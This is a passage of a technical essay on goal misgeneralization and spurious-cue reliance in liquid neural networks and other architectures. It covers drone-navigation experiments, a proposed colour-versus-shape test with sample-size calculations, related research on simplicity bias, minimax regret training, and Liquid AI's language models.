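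Failures in new scenery are harder to interpret than successes. Suppose an LSTM had learned to fly to the clearing in which the chair stood. The lawn had no such clearing, so the drone would have drifted, and an observer would have attributed this to lost skill. An observer can see that a drone is pursuing a proxy only if the proxy is in view and away from the target. CoinRun met this condition because the level still had a right-hand end after the coin had moved.

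The patio test, which included distractor chairs, came closest to showing whether the right goal was learned. The CfC succeeded on 27 of 40 flights there and the LSTM on 11. But under Chahine and colleagues' criteria, a drone that flew smoothly to a wrong chair and stopped in front of it would usually have failed by the same rule as one that veered into empty space.

Two imaginary networks show how much this can hide.

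| Outcome of 40 flights | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right chair | 27 | 27 |
| Flew smoothly to a wrong chair | 0 | 13 |
| Lost sight of every chair | 13 | 0 |

Networks A and B both have a success rate of 67.5%, but they fail for different reasons. Network A pursued the right goal whenever it was able to pursue one at all, so it needs better vision or steadier control. Network B remained skilled even when it failed, and steadier control would only make it fly to the wrong chair more reliably. Even its 27 successes are weak evidence that it learned the right goal, because a rule such as "fly to the nearest red chair" also works whenever the right chair happens to be nearest.

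A drone that picked at random among three or four equally attractive chairs would, on average, reach the right one on 10 to 13 of 40 flights, about as often as the LSTM did. This doesn't show that the LSTM was choosing at random, since a drone that often lost its way could have the same score.

The paper's main text doesn't count the failures by kind or describe how the CfC failed on its 13 unsuccessful patio flights or the NCP on its 19. If the liquid networks learned the intended goal and the LSTM did not, the LSTM's failures should include many smooth flights to wrong chairs, while the liquid networks' failures should mostly be losses of control or of the target. If the team kept recordings of the flights, someone could sort the 61 failures by kind without flying again, though the result would describe only one trained copy of each network.

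In the 2024 study, Quach and colleagues distinguished lost targets from wrong turns. A network that makes a wrong turn after a good approach has at least navigated competently up to that point. The error could come from a misgeneralized rule about when to turn, or just from mistaking blue for red in unfamiliar light.

### The closest existing study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested goal misgeneralization in liquid networks or compared it across recurrent architectures. The closest is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which separated colour from shape on a large scale but used only one architecture, a convolutional network.

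The researchers trained 298 agents, each to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained some of them again on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair.

For the 108 agents trained without distractors, a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs left out of the fitting. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the yellow gem. Both studies used convolutional networks, so whether agents favour shape or colour seems to depend on details such as the objects and how they appear in the image.

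Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked. The drones' controllers were trained on five targets, including a storage box, before being fine-tuned on one. If imitation learners behave like these maze agents, a drone could still tend somewhat to fly towards the earlier targets, and this might explain a flight towards the blue bin on the hike.

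To predict preferences from the training history, Brown and Young fitted a model with a matrix S that describes how quickly agents come to value each feature. In the simplest case, colour has strength a and shape has strength b. After training on a red chair from a neutral start, the model gives other objects these shares of the red chair's value:

red box = a²/(a² + b²),
blue chair = b²/(a² + b²).

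If b² is twice a², the blue chair gets two thirds of the value and the red box one third. Brown and Young interpret the full matrix as a measure of which objects the network's architecture treats as similar. Fitting it separately for a CfC, a GRU and an LSTM would directly compare their biases, but the study has only one architecture and one seed per training sequence. They leave other architectures to future work.

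### A test that separates colour from shape

The missing test could run in a drone simulator. In training, an expert always flies to a red chair. Each scene also contains a blue box, so that "fly to any object" doesn't work, but there are never any red boxes or blue chairs. In the test, the drone sees a blue chair and a red box at equal distances, with their sides swapped on half of the flights. If the designers want the drone to find chairs, each flight can end in one of three ways:

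- **Intended goal:** the drone comes within 2 metres of the blue chair and keeps it centred for 10 seconds.
- **Proxy, pursued competently:** the drone does the same with the red box.
- **Incompetent:** it does neither within 30 seconds.

The main result for each trained copy is its proxy preference, the share of its competent flights that end at the red box. The share of incompetent flights has to appear next to it, because we can learn little about the goal of a network that reaches something on only a tenth of its flights.

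The test needs control flights with only the blue chair in view, to show that the drone can reach it. Otherwise a drone that can't see blue chairs would look like one that prefers red boxes, and by Shah and colleagues' definition, a drone that can't see the chairs hasn't misgeneralized its goal. The objects should cover similar numbers of pixels after the image is reduced, and the experimenters should repeat the test with other colours, given what happened with the green line.

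To find out which part of a liquid network matters, they would start from a fully connected CfC with 64 units and change one thing at a time.

| Property | Starting point | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | Evenly spaced frames | Uneven frames with the true interval as an input; uneven frames with a constant interval as the input |
| Gating | CfC gate | GRU; LSTM; no gate |
| Rank of recurrent weights | Full | 5 |
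| Size | 64 units | 16; 256 |

This makes nine networks, all with the same front end, training data and method of initialisation. For the gating comparison, the number of units should be adjusted so that the networks have about the same number of parameters. Changing one property at a time would miss effects that depend on a combination of properties. For example, Tumma and colleagues' results suggest that low rank may help a CfC more than an LSTM. Testing every combination would take many more networks, so it makes sense to test the properties separately first.

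The training flights would be the same if the designers had wanted red objects instead of chairs. A network that strongly prefers shape would then have the wrong goal, with the same weights. When two cues always agree in training, no architecture can find the intended one in both cases, so the test can only measure which cue an architecture favours. Some architectures might still be better at learning from a few training flights in which the cues disagree. A second round could test this by including the red box and the blue chair together in, say, 1% of training flights.

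### How many training runs it would take

The test has to compare many trained copies, because copies of the same network can have different preferences. Let s be the standard deviation of the proxy preference between copies and δ the smallest difference between two architectures worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of training runs per architecture is about

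n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·s²/δ².

With s = 0.25 and δ = 0.2, this gives 24.5, or 25 runs per architecture. The value of s is a guess, because nobody has measured it. If half the copies had a proxy preference of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, s would be 0.3 and the test would need 36 runs per architecture. With five runs per architecture and s = 0.25, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 0.44.

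More flights per copy don't help much, because the test would need 25 training runs even with unlimited flights. Chance adds a variance of at most 0.25/m to each copy's measured preference, where m is the copy's number of competent flights. This raises the number of training runs needed, n, to 26 with 100 competent flights per copy and to 35 with ten.

Nine networks with 25 runs each make 225 runs. These would take 150 hours on one graphics processor at the 40 minutes per agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed, though a photorealistic drone simulator would take longer. Each of the eight comparisons between a variant and the starting network could also produce a false result by chance. A standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 40 runs per network, or 360 in total.

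A test of this size would compare typical copies and could easily miss a rare one. If one copy in 500 has an unusual goal, 25 runs have about a 5% chance of including such a copy. A 95% chance would require about 1,500 runs.

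## Whether architecture can reduce reliance on spurious cues

Suppose two designers each record a thousand flights to train a drone, one to fly to chairs and the other to fly to red things. Both use a red chair as the only target, so their recordings are identical, and any architecture they train will give them the same controllers. If a share p of the trained copies fly to chairs, p of them suit the first designer and at most 1 − p suit the second. The share that suits each designer, averaged over the two, therefore can't exceed one half for any architecture.

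Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, prove a version of this for image classifiers. In their training pictures, colour and shape always vary together, so one class might contain only red squares and another only blue triangles. Let Θ_fit be the set of all weight settings that classify these pictures correctly. Θ_colour contains the settings that sort every possible picture by colour, including combinations missing from training, and Θ_shape contains those that sort every picture by shape. Then

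Θ_colour ⊂ Θ_fit, Θ_shape ⊂ Θ_fit, and Θ_colour ∩ Θ_shape = ∅.

Both kinds of network fit the data perfectly, and no network belongs to both. Which kind training produces depends on the random seed and on the inductive bias of the architecture and training procedure.

Architecture can still matter, because real tasks don't split evenly between colour and shape. If designers want the network to learn shape in 90% of tasks, an architecture that learns shape in 95% of training runs gives them what they want 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). An architecture with no preference does so 50% of the time. The gain depends on the architecture's preference matching the tasks people usually set, and when designers want colour instead, the same architecture learns the wrong cue in 95% of runs.

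Cues also seldom agree in every training example. Once a few examples separate them, one rule fits the data better. The architecture affects how many such examples training needs, because it makes some cues easier to learn than others. In the two-cue neuron, for example, the stronger signal received most of the weight. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calls the ease of learning a shortcut its "availability". The measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the right answer, so it depends on the data as well as on the network.

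### Simple cues

Most networks that researchers have tested are strongly biased towards simple cues. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by counting the cuts needed to separate two classes along it. A linear feature needs one cut, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate across five bands, needs four.

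One of their artificial datasets had 50 features, each of which predicted the class perfectly on its own. One feature was linear, and the other 49 were more complex, with five slabs each. After training, they shuffled some of the features among the test examples to break their connection with the class, and measured how well the network still ranked the two classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The score stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 49 complex features, but fell to 0.5 when they shuffled only the linear one. The networks had learned only the linear feature, although they reached 100% accuracy with the complex features when the linear one was missing from the data.

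The result held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs. The GRU result is the most relevant because a CfC on evenly spaced frames is also a gated recurrent network. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues didn't test liquid networks, but the CfC's gate has no obvious feature that would prevent the same result.

They also proved a theorem for a network with one hidden layer and a dataset with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and d − 2 noise features. After training, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly as √d. This holds even for very wide networks, so extra capacity doesn't remove the bias toward the linear feature.

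Image networks behaved the same way. Each picture in another dataset had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other, and each digit was always paired with the same type of vehicle. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

The bias can even reduce accuracy on familiar data. When the researchers made the linear feature only 95% reliable and kept the 7-slab features fully reliable, fully connected networks of six sizes still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. Adversarial training and averaging several networks also failed to stop the networks from relying on the simplest features.

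Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this kind of evidence comes from semi-synthetic data, where features are easy to define. A drone's camera frames have no predefined features. Colour still seems to be a simpler cue than shape, because the network receives the red channel directly but has to assemble a chair's outline from edges.

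Experiments by Scimeca and colleagues support this. They trained networks on small pictures of triangles, squares and ellipses in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the class equally well, then tested them on pictures where the cues disagreed. Accuracy was close to 100% when colour determined the correct answer. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on scale instead. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order hardly changed across ten random starting points.

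They explain the order by how many weight settings implement each rule. Far more settings implement a rule with a short description than one with a long description, and the settings that rely on favoured cues also tend to lie in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the fit. Training is therefore more likely to reach those settings.

But Brown and Young's maze agents generally relied on shape more than colour, so "simple" can't just mean what looks simple to a person. The seed can also matter a great deal, as it did in whether agents preferred a green line or a yellow gem. It may matter this much mainly when the options are closely matched, as they were there, with neither colour grid obviously simpler than the other.

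### Convolutions, transformers and bottlenecks

Scimeca and colleagues ran the same tests on a plain feed-forward network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. These designs differ far more than a CfC does from a GRU. Colour dominated in all three. The convolutional network also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, but when the answer followed any cue other than colour, the other two got only a third of the answers right, no better than guessing among three classes. The researchers conclude that the order of preference depends on the cues and not on the architecture. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three architectures and small images, but the results do make it less likely that replacing one recurrent module with another would reverse a preference for colour.

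*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) casts more doubt on whether replacing a single module can reduce reliance on spurious cues. It reports that no single layer of a vision model is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers typically encode the spurious feature, later ones lose the intended feature, and interactions between layers are crucial. This is compatible with Chahine and colleagues' idea that a recurrent module affects what the front end learns. It also means that a spurious cue can already be in the front end's features, where any recurrent module can use it.

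A bottleneck is a narrow layer that limits how much information passes through, such as the NCP's 19 neurons. It may not reduce reliance on spurious cues, because it removes information the network doesn't need during training, and when two cues always agree, the network needs only one of them. If colour takes less capacity to encode than shape, a narrower bottleneck makes the network more likely to keep colour.

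Object-centric designs turn an image into a list of objects, each with its own position, colour and shape. This should reduce reliance on background cues, because a chair and the clearing behind it become separate entries, and a controller can use one without the other. But "chair" and "red" are properties of the same entry, so the controller still has to select objects by one or the other. The list would make that choice easier to inspect, and a designer who knew the intended property could remove colour from the list before training.

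### Whether small size helps

A small network has less room to memorise exceptions, which can help or hinder learning the intended rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found a large benefit from small size. They used two image datasets in which a spurious cue usually matched the label. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the photographs were women. In Waterbirds, the task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. They gave extra weight in training to rare combinations, such as blond men, so that every group counted equally.

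On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the widest ones had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit all the training data. The larger models had better average accuracy on both datasets, so choosing by average accuracy alone would have favored them.

The artificial data in the same study show how this can happen. The spurious cue matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples and was almost free of noise, so a rule that uses only this cue gets just the 300 exceptions wrong. The intended features were noisy, and at the noise level the researchers chose, the best rule that uses only those features gets about 16% of the examples wrong, or 476. A network that can memorise examples therefore needs to memorise fewer of them to reach zero training error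 if it relies on the spurious cue. A network too small to memorise the 300 exceptions gets them wrong if it uses that cue. Because of their extra weight, the exceptions make up half of the training score, so this network does better with the intended features.

This benefit depends on knowing which examples are the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found that, without the extra weight on those examples, models of every size did badly on the rare groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studied ordinary training across several families of image networks and a language model. Larger models never did worse on the rare groups. Size made little difference for image networks trained from scratch. Among networks first trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task, and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds,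 going from 18 to 152 layers lowered the worst-group error by about 18%.

Small networks can also be more prone to shortcuts. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) tests whether transformers can learn to tell if the sum of a list of integers is odd or even. The shortcut is to check only the largest number. When the shortcut gave the right answer in 90% of the training examples, two-layer transformers learned the real rule in 77% of runs, while single-layer ones kept using the shortcut.

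The two-layer transformers never learned the real rule when the shortcut was right only half the time, even though this made it useless as a predictor. A misleading cue had apparently helped them towards the real rule, which is the opposite of what the usual advice to balance the data would lead us to expect. This is one artificial task, but it shows that a network can be too small to learn anything except the shortcut.

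Small size therefore helps when the intended rule is simple and training penalises the exceptions, but hurts when the intended rule is the more complex one. The drone recordings had no labels for spurious cues, so they resemble the ordinary training that Pham and colleagues studied, in which small size brought no benefit. Lechner and colleagues also found that larger image networks transferred better in closed-loop control. If 19 neurons do protect a controller, the more likely reason is that they limit what it can memorise about sequences of frames, since the front end, which has nearly all the parameters, processes the content of each frame.

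### Changes to training and data

Simpler measures than changing the architecture can also reduce reliance on spurious cues. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that networks trained with a larger learning rate rely less on such cues. The drone team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, so if the CfC ended up with a higher rate than the LSTM, that could explain part of its advantage on the campus.

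*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a regression model, relying on a spurious feature reduces error on data like the training data, up to a point. A team that tunes a network by keeping the settings with the lowest loss on recorded data may therefore select for spurious cues without meaning to.

More varied data address the problem more directly, provided they vary the spurious cue independently of the target. Chahine and colleagues recorded flights in three seasons, which breaks the correlation between the target and green leaves. Adding more seasons would not break the correlation between "chair" and "red". Similarly, in the robot experiment of Xing and colleagues, more demonstrations of the same two pairs of viewpoint and instruction would have left viewpoint and instruction correlated, whereas a few with the pairs swapped would have separated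 them.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training on varied examples protects a model against spurious cues that weren't in those examples. The study fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, one with 11 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on pictures in which a familiar association misleads, then tested them on pictures with other types of misleading association. As the share of misleading pictures in the fine-tuning data rose from 0% to 100%, both models got better at the new misleading pictures and worse at ordinary ones. They may have got worse at ordinary pictures because they had been using shortcuts to answer those questions correctly.

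Removing data can also help. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples from the common groups until the groups were the same size. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the total, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Balancing the groups again requires someone to have labelled the cue.

### Minimax regret training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method looks for the revealing situations automatically. It relies on regret, the difference between the best reward that any policy could earn on a level and the reward the agent earns there:

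regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ the level and V the expected reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret on whichever mix Λ is worst for it:

minimise over π [ max over Λ of regret(π, Λ) ].

Suppose a drone earns 1 for reaching the chair but has learned to fly to red things, and 1% of its training scenes contain a blue chair and a red box. The drone loses only 0.01 on average by following the wrong rule, so training may never correct it. If an adversary (a second process that picks scenes to maximise regret) chose the scenes, it would present only those with the blue chair and red box, and the average loss would rise to 1.

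Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This is because the policy's regret on any mix can't exceed its worst-case regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, since an agent that sees the whole level could act perfectly on each one. Conversely, a policy that does this well on every mix must have nearly minimal worst-case regret. The bound is looser for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, as a drone does, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

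The theorem doesn't depend on the architecture. The researchers note that they ask whether goal misgeneralization is possible under each way of training and don't model inductive bias.

The researchers tested the idea in three small mazes. Two were versions of Langosco and colleagues' games, one with cheese in the corner and one with keys and chests. In the third, the cheese usually lies on a dish. To make the dish the easier cue, they encoded it six times in the agent's input and the cheese once. The share of training levels that separate the proxy from the true goal ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with further runs at zero and 100%.

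Two training methods approximated the adversary. Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the results that cause high regret. Both require the best possible reward on a level, which the researchers either computed exactly by solving the maze or estimated from the agent's highest score on that level.

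In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned to go to the cheese when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of revealing levels, down to one in 100,000.

The practical versions fell short of the theorem in several ways:

- PLR can replay only levels it has already drawn, so it failed when revealing levels were too rare.
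- With no revealing levels at all, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them.
- In the keys maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Revealing levels there had only three chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high score by chance, and the method took its poor score for the best available.

The approach also assumes that the agent can train in the revealing levels and receives a correct reward there. A drone that learns from recordings has no such levels and no reward. A simulator with an expert program, like the one in Quach and colleagues' study, could provide both, but someone would have to decide whether the expert flies to the blue chair or the red box. The original recordings lack that information, and the adversary doesn't supply it, since it only finds the scenes where the choice matters.

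Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeat a warning from Ngo and colleagues that is relevant to liquid networks. A technique that keeps a system capable in new surroundings without changing its goal could make matters worse, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more capably. A steadier recurrent module is such a technique unless it also changes the controller's goal.

### Liquid AI's language models

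The developers of liquid networks founded a company, Liquid AI, that now sells language models under the "liquid" name. In its July 2025 announcement of the second generation, LFM2, the company promised "better generalization" than traditional transformers. These language models are not large versions of the networks that flew the drone.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an automated search for the model's design. The search assembled candidate models from many kinds of building block, including CfCs and Liquid-S4, a state-space model from the same research group. It trained the candidates, ran them on a phone and a laptop, and compared their speed, memory use and quality on more than 50 internal tests. It repeatedly selected a mixture of gated short convolutions and a few attention layers rather than CfCs or Liquid-S4.

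A gated short convolution computes three vectors, B, C and v, from each token's representation. It then calculates

output = linear layer applied to C · conv(B · v),

where the dots multiply the vectors element by element and "conv" is a weighted sum over the current token and the two before it. B and C depend on the input, which is a distant resemblance to the CfC's gate. But the block has no differential equation, no time variable and no hidden state that passes from one step to the next. Attention layers, the main component of ordinary transformers, retrieve information from further back.

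Liquid AI released the third generation in October 2026. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that the company repeated the search on 14 combinations of devices and software, with more emphasis on long documents and on agents that use tools. It replaced some convolutions with sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 256 tokens, because this gave the best balance of quality and speed.

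| Model | Layers | Gated convolutions | Tokens per convolution | Sliding-window attention | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 16 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 30 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 24 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

None of these layers is an LTC or a CfC. The models are also much larger than the drone controllers. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), for example, has 24 billion parameters, about 2 billion of which are active for each token. The models keep only one of the four properties associated with the word "liquid", a form of input-dependent gating, which many other language models also have.

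Liquid AI's search selected blocks for quality, speed and memory on small devices and didn't measure reliance on spurious cues, so it doesn't show that CfCs generalize badly. But the choice of blocks means that the drone results can't be evidence about these language models, or vice versa. Increasing model size may not solve the problem either. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links some of language models' confident false statements to spurious associations in their training text, and describes these errors as persisting with scale.

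In *Simulating Distribution Dynamics*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a liquid module to a standard object detector, trained it on sunny daytime street scenes and tested it at night and in rain and fog. They report significant improvements. But their method also blurs the image features, adds noise to them, passes them through an LSTM and uses two extra training objectives, so the improvement doesn't measure what the liquid module contributes.

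### Where an architectural bias is a reasonable tool

Building a bias against a cue into the architecture makes sense when the designer can tell before training that no one will want the system to follow that cue. Sensor noise is the clearest case. A designer might want a drone to fly to red things, but hardly any designer would want it to follow flicker or glare, so a bias against fast, random fluctuations helps in almost every task. A slowly responding neuron has this bias, and the low-rank CfCs, with their damped memory, may have it too. However, a controller that smooths too much will react late to a real obstacle.

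The case for excluding inputs from the distant past is more mixed. A short memory may have helped the CfC in Seaquest, and the designer often knows in advance how much memory a task requires. But a drone has to remember a target hidden behind a tree, and Amiri and colleagues' CfC did well with sequences longer than the GRU's. A short memory also wouldn't prevent a network from relying on the expanding view that accompanies forward flight, because the expansion is visible in just two frames.

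An architectural bias is the wrong way to choose between two plausible goals, such as flying to a red object and flying to a chair. The chair's redness and shape arrive in the same frame, from the same pixels, with much the same timing and noise, so using slower or fewer neurons will not separate them. An architecture may still favour one, but a designer who wanted to rely on that preference would have to measure it over many seeds and with other objects and colours, and it still might not carry over to the real task. It is simpler to record some flights to a blue chair with a red box in view, which is equivalent to moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels.
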